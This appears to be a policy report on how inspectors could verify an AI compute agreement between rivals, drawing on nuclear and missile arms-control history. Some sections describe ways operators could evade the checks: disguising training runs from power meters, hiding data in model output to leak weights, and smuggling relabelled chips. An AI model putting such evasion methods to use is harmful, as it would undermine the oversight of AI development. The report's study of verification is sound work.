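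Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track chip production, but only three mention inspecting the factories. That is a weakness, because a registry based on false production figures will not reveal the chips those figures omit.

### Identifying and locating a chip

A printed serial number is easy to remove. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a case against a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips.

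A secret key built into the chip is a better identifier. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the registry. Someone who has only copied the label can't produce the right signature. Some AI chips already have security features like this, but Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around on-chip methods until engineers have done much more development and testing.

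The same exchange can show how far a chip could be from the server. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip must be within 1,500 km. In practice it will be closer, because signals in optical fibre are about a third slower. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip appear further away, but can't make it appear nearer. This is precise enough to detect a chip that has left the country, provided nobody has extracted its key. It can't place the chip in a particular building, and it doesn't work for chips that are offline, so inspectors would still have to visit.

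By December 2025, Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from such delays. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed making location verification compulsory for exported advanced chips. Both are American measures aimed largely at smuggling to China, and they fall far short of a registry run jointly by two rivals. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in a chip made for the Chinese market. Beijing is unlikely to trust an American company's assurances, but it might accept location checks if it could inspect the technology and if chips in the United States were subject to the same checks.

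Existing law provides for little independent checking. Ansari finds that compute rules in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. Export controls depend on officials being able to detect chips diverted through third countries, but don't provide a way to do it.

### What the checks might cost

Baker used what he calls back-of-the-envelope calculations to compare the burden of inspecting chips with that of the IAEA inspections states already accept. The IAEA was making about 2,900 field inspections a year. Estimates of the number of large data centers worldwide ranged from 100 to 1,000, so even at the high end, the same number of inspections would allow nearly three visits a year to each.

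He then estimated how many items inspectors would have to examine. He put the IAEA's total at about 140,000 items a year, plus 25,000 seals. For chips, he assumed a stock of 2.5 billion, far above actual production, and a violation that needed between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year. Inspectors would then have to check between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. He also estimated that, even if AI chips produced the entire world's output, the working time lost to chip inspections would cost 0.006 per cent of gross world product, compared with 0.002 per cent for nuclear inspections.

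The assumption about the stock was very cautious. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The sampling formula gives only about 4,650 checks a year for that stock and a violation of 10,000 chips. The assumed size of the violation looks less safe, because smaller clusters become worth hiding as algorithms improve. To find 100 missing chips in the same stock, inspectors would need to check about 460,000.

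Baker's estimates also leave out the cost of developing and manufacturing the verification hardware, and they assume inspectors can check factories without stopping production. Still, the IAEA's entire verification budget was about $150 million in 2022. If the main job is confirming that large numbers of declared chips are where they should be, cost is unlikely to be why states refuse.

### The opening inventory

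Every later calculation depends on PB, the opening stock. If a state leaves something out of its first declaration, its accounts can still balance for years.

North Korea's opening declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, included about 90 grams of plutonium, which the government said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors could test this claim because one isotope in plutonium, plutonium-241, gradually decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several separations in different years, and the plutonium didn't match the waste.

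American intelligence helped the IAEA identify two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste, and in February 1993 the agency asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it later suspended its withdrawal. The IAEA had good evidence that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but it couldn't establish whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or enough for a bomb.

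South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material that October, but President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal until March 1993 that the country had built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Inspectors had to work out whether a plant that had enriched uranium for more than a decade could have made more than the government had declared. They went through the plant's operating records and calculated how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced. At first they could not reconcile the figures for uranium-235. After further work, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration, allowing for the uncertainties. It could reach that conclusion because South Africa had kept the records and let inspectors go almost anywhere they asked.

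### Chips sold before the count began

Checking an opening inventory of AI chips would be more like checking South Africa's than North Korea's, because investigators would work mainly from old records. Chips have no equivalent of americium to show when they were made or how their owner has used them. They also don't emit the radiation that makes uranium and plutonium unusually easy to track, even through a wall.

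But manufacturers and suppliers outside the declaring country hold many of the records. A state that buys chips abroad can't erase the seller's invoices the way South Africa could have destroyed its own plant's logbooks. Investigators could start with production and sales records, then ask each buyer to show its chips or prove where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

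Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only about 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites and had none of an inspector's powers. Resale makes chips harder to trace, and smuggling breaks the record of who holds them. A government may not know how many smuggled chips are in its territory, and the companies holding them have good reason not to declare them. An amnesty for owners who register during the first few months would probably get more chips declared than threats would. Under the reference agreement, Washington would have to promise not to punish Chinese companies for chips they had obtained in breach of American export controls, and it would be hard to persuade Congress to accept this.

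Small errors matter here, as they do at Rokkasho. One per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough for four 48,000-chip clusters, each of which could perform 10^26 FLOP in 60 days.

Hidden chips lose their usefulness faster than hidden plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so material missing from an opening declaration remains a threat indefinitely. Chips wear out, and newer ones soon outperform them. If the registry captures all new production, the hidden stock can only shrink, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors then need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. But better algorithms make each surviving chip more useful. The first few years would probably be the most dangerous, because the hidden chips would still be close to the best available and inspectors would have had the least time to trace them.

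## Checking what a declared data center computes

Inspectors can use a complete chip registry to learn where the chips are, but not what they are computing. The same cluster can train a model one month and run computations for an air force the next, without any chips being moved. Plutonium is simpler to check in this respect, because nobody can use it while it stays in a sealed store.

Under the reference agreement, inspectors at a declared data center would need to know whether each declared training run was as large as the developer said, and whether the rest of the chips' time went into an undeclared run. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate goals because an accurate record of one run doesn't rule out a second, undeclared one.

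Cloud companies already record chip-hours, network traffic and power use for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable today. But they come from the companies that inspectors would be checking, and a rival government will want evidence that doesn't depend on those companies.

### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

American inspectors faced a similar problem in 1988 at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. The plant had assembled both the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The missiles were hard to tell apart from outside. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, their first stages were similar, and they left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was 20 cm longer.

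The treaty let up to 30 inspectors live beside the plant for up to 13 years. They could not enter it, but they could patrol the perimeter and check what came out, day and night. They could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and X-ray it to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile and look inside its canister.

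For reciprocity, the Soviet Union received a matching right in Utah, where its inspectors watched a plant at Magna that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The Federation of American Scientists reports that between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week. At first, the inspectors checked them by eye, with a tape measure and a measuring rod, for anything at least as big as the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across.

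This arrangement, called portal monitoring, let inspectors conclude that no banned missile had left through the gate, without learning how the plant built the permitted ones. It worked because missiles are big and have to leave the factory to be useful. But an AI model can fit on one hard drive, and a state can use it in the building where it trained it. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, take up about 810 GB at two bytes each.

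The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, caused more trouble than the tape measures. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, equipment and operating procedures. On 1 March 1990, a railcar carrying a missile came out before the two sides had agreed the machine was ready. The Americans kept the railcar under watch in their compound until 9 March, when Soviet officials moved it out without an X-ray. The inspectors did look inside the canister, but two more railcars left that day without X-rays.

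The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister. US and Soviet experts then spent five days at the plant, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then the inspectors had been at Votkinsk for almost 21 months. An AI agreement would face the same risk of delay with any device that needs the host's approval, and a complicated device gives the host more to object to.

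### Why New START dropped portal monitoring

Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001. Separate monitoring under START I had begun at Votkinsk in January 1995, with inspectors recording the serial number of each missile that left the factory but not using X-rays. Russia could also monitor a factory in Utah that assembled the Peacekeeper missile, but that right lapsed in April 2001 because the United States had stopped making Peacekeepers, according to DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a Pentagon fact sheet. After that, American monitors remained at Votkinsk, but Russia had no monitors at a factory in the United States.

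The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that Russia wanted looser rules on mobile missiles partly because the existing ones affected only Russian forces. The United States was willing to agree because it was less worried about these missiles. It had counted them for 15 years and trusted its figures, and Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. One American inspector called the work at the Votkinsk missile plant "very monotonous" and said that months could pass without a missile to inspect.

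New START relied on notice and satellites instead. Russia had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left Votkinsk, and again when it arrived. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* says this made the missile easier to track by satellite. Each missile also kept its serial number. Some American critics thought this was too little. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* counted the loss of the checks on mobile missiles among the most significant changes from START I. A critic writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) had expected the new treaty to build on portal monitoring.

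Washington's reasons for relaxing don't currently apply to AI, because nobody has 15 years of reliable counts of training runs and both the United States and China are still building clusters. Russia's complaint does apply, since a country with most of the large clusters would also host most of the monitors and might come to see the arrangement as one-sided.

### Recomputing parts of a training run

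In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one of the first detailed schemes for checking training runs. As Ansari describes it, software built into each chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights and record a hash of it, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights.

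The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole run, including the snapshots, the training data and the order in which the chips used it. Inspectors would first check that the snapshots match the hashes from the chips. They would then load one snapshot onto another cluster, train it on the data the record lists next, and see whether they arrive at the next snapshot. Training involves some randomness and each step depends on the one before, so it is hard to invent a convincing series of snapshots without doing the training.

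Inspectors wouldn't have to repeat the whole run. Suppose the record divides it into 1,000 stretches, of which 50 are false. If inspectors recompute 45 stretches at random, the chance that they hit at least one false stretch is

1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90

For the run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example, this would take 4.5 per cent of the original compute, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 chips of the same type could do it in 27 days. That is affordable but slow if the parties want to step in before the developer starts using the model.

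Inspectors can also use the logs to find runs missing from the records. If 10,000 of a state's 100,000 declared chips have worked on a secret run, one chip in ten carries hashes that fit no declared model. By the sampling formula for chip inventories, inspectors who checked the logs of 23 randomly chosen chips would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of these chips.

All of this assumes that the chips' software accurately records what happened. Both sides must also trust the cluster that repeats the computation. Shavit suggested a neutral cluster under joint control because zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, were far too slow for a job of this size.

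Chips also round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. An honest recomputation may therefore differ slightly from the next snapshot, and any tolerance that inspectors allow gives a cheat some room. Recognising data and code prepared to pass a partial recomputation is another problem, which Baker and colleagues list as unsolved. Ansari classes the whole approach as plausible but without a working prototype.

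### Accounting for the rest of the time

When chips lack trustworthy logs, inspectors need another way to check for hidden runs. Baker and colleagues suggest adding up the compute used by all declared work and comparing it with the total the cluster could have done, as estimated from sensors such as power meters. This resembles material accounting for plutonium, but counts operations instead of kilograms.

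But nobody knows exactly how much computation a cluster should have done. The 10,000 chips in the example performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days because they ran at 40 per cent of their top speed. Suppose the operator declares 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and says the chips ran at only 30 per cent. If inspectors can't disprove that, the operator may have used 5 × 10^24 FLOP for undeclared work. This is a quarter of the total, compared with the 1 per cent uncertainty at a reprocessing plant.

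Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to learn how to estimate the highest speed a given workload could reach on a given cluster, and how much power it should draw. Until they do, this kind of accounting is likely to catch only operators who hide a large share of their compute or lie about it clumsily.

### Recording what leaves the building

A data center's nearest equivalent to the gate at Votkinsk is its connection to the outside world. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a device on every cable in and out. The device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, who would record when each arrived. The operator would have to store the traffic itself.

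Later, the inspectors could pick any hash and demand the matching data. The operator would send it to a secure facility, where computers would run the declared model on the recorded input and check that it produced the recorded output. The inspectors wouldn't see the data, and only a little of it would need checking. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

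The design requires little trust, and neither side has to rely on a processor that the other built. A passive piece of glass splits the light in the cable that carries the hashes to the inspectors and gives the operator a copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is going out. Other splitters let each side watch the other's components. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither can choose the result.

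The inspectors would learn only whether the traffic matched the declared work. A secret training run could still go ahead inside the data center, and the device is there to stop its results from getting out. Cankaya and colleagues accept that nobody can block every bit. Even a small leak matters because some results are tiny. The answer to a military planner's question might take one line, far less data than a set of model weights.

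Larger leaks are also possible at present. Because recomputed answers don't always match exactly, an operator could conceal a small amount of information in a model's ordinary output, which Cankaya and colleagues put at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, one terabyte of weights would leak in less than three days. This is a worst case, with every chip serving customers at full capacity and the operator controlling all the answers. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable would reduce the leak, and DeepSeek released such software for a large commercial model in April 2026.

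Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-center link carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built traffic filters that work at the higher speed, but those filters are designed for owners who trust their own equipment. The designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

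The design also assumes that no other cable or radio link leaves the building, and somebody would have to check that in person. Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious version with taps between the chips, where data from the training passes. This version would reveal much more about the computation, but its strongest forms would need new hardware next to the chips.

### Metering the power

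Training also makes a data center's power demand rise and fall roughly once a second. In each cycle of a run, thousands of chips compute at high power at the same time and then exchange results, and their power falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange. A cluster that serves customers has no such shared cycle because requests arrive and finish at different times.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a building's supply could detect this rhythm. They had no measurements from a real AI data center, so they simulated the power draw. The main job was a training run in half of the simulations and serving customers in the other half. It always accounted for 90 per cent of peak power, and small training jobs made up the rest.

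Slow chips, heat and network congestion make the rhythm of a real training run drift, so it is harder to detect than a steady one. In the simulation, a simple test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of perfectly steady runs but only 23 per cent of runs that drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that tracks a faint tone as its pitch changes.

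The method cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame it measures how strongly each of 23 frequencies stands out from the rest. It then looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that has the highest score:

V = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₃₆ − J) / 36

Each L measures how much the chosen frequency stands out in that frame, and J is the number of steps up or down in frequency along the path. The penalty J gives a slowly drifting tone an advantage over random peaks that jump between frequencies. The system raises an alarm when V passes a threshold, which was about 0.91 in the simulation. In one example, a cluster serving customers scored 0.73.

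When the operator didn't try to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96 per cent of them, even with the largest drift, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. An electricity company's billing meter would be much too slow, but the equipment needn't be exotic.

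At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period, an innocent data center would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from a whole day, aiming for one false alarm per 1,000 innocent data centers. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

The researchers also tested eight ways of disguising a run from the meter. Only one was much use against the new method, and in its strongest form it hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the combined test still caught 87 per cent of those runs. Nearly all of the remaining 13 per cent would have escaped however long the inspectors watched.

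Two versions of the disguise needed 93 and 267 per cent more compute to train a model equally well, and the one that needed less was also harder to detect. At 93 per cent extra, the 60-day run in the example would take 116 days on the same chips. That delay could matter a good deal to a government in a race, but less to one with spare chips. The figures come from training a model with 30 million parameters on a single chip, however. Llama 3.1 has more than 10,000 times as many parameters, and the extra compute needed may be quite different at that scale.

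A power meter is attractive because inspectors can own it and put it outside the operator's equipment, so they don't have to trust the operator's chips or staff. It is closer to the tape measure at Magna than to CargoScan. Inspectors would still have to guard it against tampering and place it where other equipment doesn't smooth out the signal. Data centers may install smoothing equipment anyway to protect the grid, in which case the meter would have to go closer to the chips.

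For the reference agreement, the bigger weakness is that the meter detects a rhythm but gives little idea of how much training produced it. Smaller training runs, which would be legal, have a rhythm too. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, may also repeat in a regular cycle. Reinforcement learning is likely to cause the opposite error. The meter could misclassify chips generating the model's attempts as chips serving customers, and so miss a large part of the training compute.

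Most evidence from real hardware comes from measurements taken much closer to the chip. Kimpson and colleagues cite one experiment in which a fast probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. In another, readings from the chips' own sensors identified training 98.2 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the operator disguised the hardest cases. The simulated training follows published measurements and looks realistic to data-center engineers. The researchers devised the simulated customer service themselves and haven't compared it with real data. A test at a working data center, with its owner's consent, would be more useful than another simulation.

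### Building the check into the chip

A chip could report its own work. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs and measures its network traffic, memory use and power. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a hostile state, because Nvidia designed them to find faults and the chip's low-level software can access them.

The H100 can also produce a report of the software it is running, signed with a secret key from the factory. In principle, a developer could use this to show that a cluster ran only the declared program. But in April 2026 Ansari found that the feature worked for jobs on one chip but not yet for jobs spread across many, so it could not be used for frontier training. Nvidia had said that broader support would follow. Intel's SGX, a comparable feature for ordinary processors, has a long record of security holes.

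More secure designs exist on paper. One would route all of the AI chip's instructions and data through a separate processor in a tamper-proof case. This processor would count the operations and erase its secret keys if anybody opened the case. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip. Another design would scatter up to 10,000 small circuits across the chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down with use. Together, the circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

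In the second design, the chip stops working when the allowance runs out, so whoever issues new allowances can shut down another country's data centers. Few governments would accept that from a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A circuit that only counts and reports would still be easier to agree on.

Mechanisms inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, according to Baker and colleagues, but they also require the most trust. China would have to believe that an American design contains no back door, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei's. Hidden changes to a chip can't be repaired once it is in use, and a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues concluded that no single technique for detecting them is good enough against a highly capable opponent.

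These features would also take years to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centers. For those five and a half to eight years, most of the world's compute would come from chips without the features.

An agreement that took effect sooner would have to start with equipment that can be installed around existing chips, and power meters look like the best candidate. A meter alarm at a data center that claims only to serve customers would not prove a violation, but it would give inspectors a reason to ask what was running at the time. An operator with an innocent explanation could run the same job again while the inspectors watched the meter. If the operator said the job was a small training run that the agreement permits, the inspectors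 could ask for its training record and recompute part of it.

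## Inspecting without exposing secrets

To recompute part of a training run, inspectors need the developer's weights, data and code, which a rival government would also want. Weapons inspectors have long faced a similar problem, because what they learn while checking a missile base can also be used to attack it.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because monitoring that would deter cheating can also reveal too much. In its model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. The monitoring must be good enough to deter the first state from cheating, but not reveal so much that the second would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement.

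Let τ be the chance that monitoring detects cheating in a given period. More access raises τ but also exposes more. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if

τ_min ≤ τ_max

where τ_min is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and τ_max is the highest that the inspected state can allow without making itself too vulnerable. Suppose that deterring a secret training run takes a 70 per cent chance of detection, but any access that gives more than 50 per cent reveals too much. Splitting the difference doesn't help. At 60 per cent, the inspections would be too weak to deter cheating and too revealing to accept.

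In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Near-perfect monitoring would then be harmless, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. So a technique that protects secrets may do more for an agreement than one that only improves detection.

The history mostly fits. In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want France to find out. The naval treaties of the period avoided the problem because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them.

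Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had both hidden the weapons programmes and protected Saddam himself. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive ones and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their account of Iraq's motives is more convincing than their claim about the war, since Washington was also trying to overthrow Saddam's government.

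In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed the access. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power. τ_max therefore depends partly on leaders' beliefs, which can change.

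### Missiles, microbes and clusters

The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains this with two variables. Distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, determines how much else they will see. The paper classifies 24 weapons technologies by these two variables, and some changed category over time.

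| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones |

Long-range missiles have the best prospects for arms control, but this was not always the case. When Washington and Moscow discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides signed their first missile limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise the change in the rockets. The two explanations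 are compatible, since satellite photographs are more useful when military missiles and space rockets are visibly different.

Biotechnology is in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where inspectors have to look closely but can't do so without seeing much else. Daley's example is a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a building full of valuable and unrelated processes. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology is fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, so states could accept intensive inspections. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, making an attack less likely.

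Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. This is a forecast, because AI isn't one of their 24 technologies and their rules exclude components such as microprocessors. They also have in mind military AI software, whose purpose may be visible only in its code. Inspectors would have an easier task under the reference agreement because it covers every large training run, military or civilian. They have to distinguish large runs from other computing but don't have to establish what a run is for.

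Daley places AI clusters between missiles and biotechnology. They are big and visible, like missile silos, but one cluster may do many kinds of work. An inspector checking the size of a training run could therefore also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. On integration, clusters look at least as difficult as biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe found that when technologies were easy to recognise but widely used, states tended to rely on their own intelligence gathering or to restrict where, when and how closely inspectors could look.

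### Escorts, covers and managed access

The simplest restrictions need little technology. Escorts from the host country stay with inspectors throughout a visit. Under the INF Treaty, if inspectors wanted a photograph of something the host hadn't explained, an escort took it for them.

New START let inspectors count the warheads on a missile without seeing their design. The host could cover each warhead, as long as inspectors could still tell how many there were. A cover had to be loose enough to hide the warhead's exact shape but tight enough that it couldn't hide a second one.

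Managed access is a way to inspect a whole site without exposing its secrets. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to pick a limited number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If the host refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

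These methods would work well for counting chips. Staff could switch off screens and cover unrelated equipment while inspectors checked identifiers. But they are much less useful for checking a computation, because the evidence inspectors need is itself secret.

### A device that both sides must trust

An information barrier deals with this by having a machine process the secret measurements and show the inspector only the result. For example, a detector could measure the radiation from a closed container and turn on a green light if the container held more than an agreed mass of plutonium.

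The host fears that the machine will reveal secrets, perhaps by storing the full measurement or transmitting it by radio. The inspector fears that it will give false results, perhaps because the host has programmed it to show green for any container. Each side has reason to distrust a machine built by the other. Once the machine has measured a real warhead, the host is unlikely to let the inspector take it home and open it up.

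The two sides can build many copies of the inspection equipment and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. This gives the inspector a good chance of finding a fault built into many of the copies, but it can't reveal one that somebody adds after the choice. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) warns that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex, and therefore harder for both sides to approve.

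### Testing a warhead without measuring it

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, proposes a test that never records the secret, so no machine is needed to hide it. The test adapts zero-knowledge proofs from cryptography to a physical object.

The test checks whether other warheads are identical to a reference warhead that the inspector believes is real, perhaps one the inspector picked from a deployed missile. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead to detectors behind it. The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the detectors need no electronics. Dense parts of a warhead block more neutrons and leave fewer bubbles, much as bones leave a shadow on an X-ray.

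That pattern of bubbles would reveal the design. The host therefore prepares the detectors in private, by exposing them to neutrons until they already contain the complementary pattern. Suppose the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,200 bubbles, which is what a fresh detector would show with nothing in front of it. At one position, a real warhead lets through enough neutrons for 500. The host preloads that detector with 700, and the inspection adds the other 500:

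700 + 500 = 1,200

Where a real warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 900 bubbles in a detector, the host preloads that detector with 300. If the warhead is real, every detector ends up with about 1,200 bubbles. The inspector learns nothing about the design from this total because they could have predicted it without any warhead in the room.

If a fake lets through only enough neutrons for 400 bubbles at the first position, the detector there will show 1,100 instead of 1,200. Random variation in a count of 1,200 is about √1,200, or 35, so a shortfall of 100 is hard to explain by chance.

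The host could try to cheat by preloading detectors to match the fake. To prevent this, the host has to supply two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly assigns one to the reference warhead and the other to the warhead under test. A set that matches the fake has an even chance of ending up behind the real warhead, where the total comes out wrong. The host has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3 per cent, of guessing right five times in a row, so Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

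Testing several warheads together makes cheating harder. Suppose the host presents nine fakes alongside one real reference warhead, with nine sets of detectors to match the fakes. There is a one in ten chance that the only honest set goes to the reference warhead and everything looks right. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and if the measurement misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the host's total chance of escaping is

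0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

A cheating host also risks revealing its secrets. If the preload doesn't match the object, the detectors show a pattern, and the inspector may learn something from it.

### What the experiments achieved

The 2014 results were calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a later test of the method on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood. The team used seven detectors and added up ten exposures of about four minutes each.

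When the test object matched the reference, the counts varied around the agreed total about as much as chance would predict. The researchers could easily tell when they swapped the pattern from left to right, or added or removed a steel cube. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. Chance alone would produce such a result about 1.3 per cent of the time, and Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter test or more repetition for these cases.

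The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. The host also has to preload the detectors very accurately, because any error could leak a little information when inspectors test many warheads.

Another method sends neutrons through the warhead and a filter whose contents only the host knows. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment in which the method could show whether two objects had the same shape and mix of isotopes. At most, inspectors could work out the combined mass and isotopes of the object and the filter. If the filter contained one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, they would learn nothing useful about a warhead.

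No treaty has used either method. Past agreements limited missiles and bombers partly because inspectors had no reliable way to verify that a state had dismantled its warheads. In 2023, after decades of research, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still described the best protocol as not fully worked out. This is a reason not to expect a quick solution for AI.

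### Commitments and trusted data centers

An AI developer can send inspectors a hash of its training record, which works something like a sealed envelope. Cryptographers call this a commitment. If the contents are easy to guess, however, inspectors could work them out from the hash. For example, if the record only gave the number of chips, they could hash every plausible number until one matched. The developer should therefore add a long random number to the record before hashing it.

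A cryptographic commitment lets inspectors check that the developer hasn't changed its records, but the records may have been false from the start. Inspectors still have to link the hash to what the chips did, and somebody eventually has to examine some of the records behind it.

The most common proposal is to examine the developer's weights, data and code in a small data center that both sides trust. The machines there would recompute part of the training run and output only a verdict, so the whole building would act as an information barrier. Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the things engineers still have to build. Both sides would need to guard the site, inspect the hardware and approve the software, and neither could be allowed to add even a cable on its own.

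Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar idea, a neutral third party that learns everything but reports only whether a state complied. This removes the trade-off in principle, but each side has to believe that the third party is impartial and that the other side hasn't infiltrated it. Iraq's experience with the CIA gives states good reason to worry.

Limiting the output to yes or no protects the weights very well. The 810 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B contain about 6.5 trillion bits. Even if the facility leaked one bit per second through its verdicts, copying them out would take about 200,000 years. But a badly chosen question can reveal an important fact in a single verdict, such as whether a model trained on submarine sonar recordings, so the parties would have to agree on the questions as carefully as on the machines.

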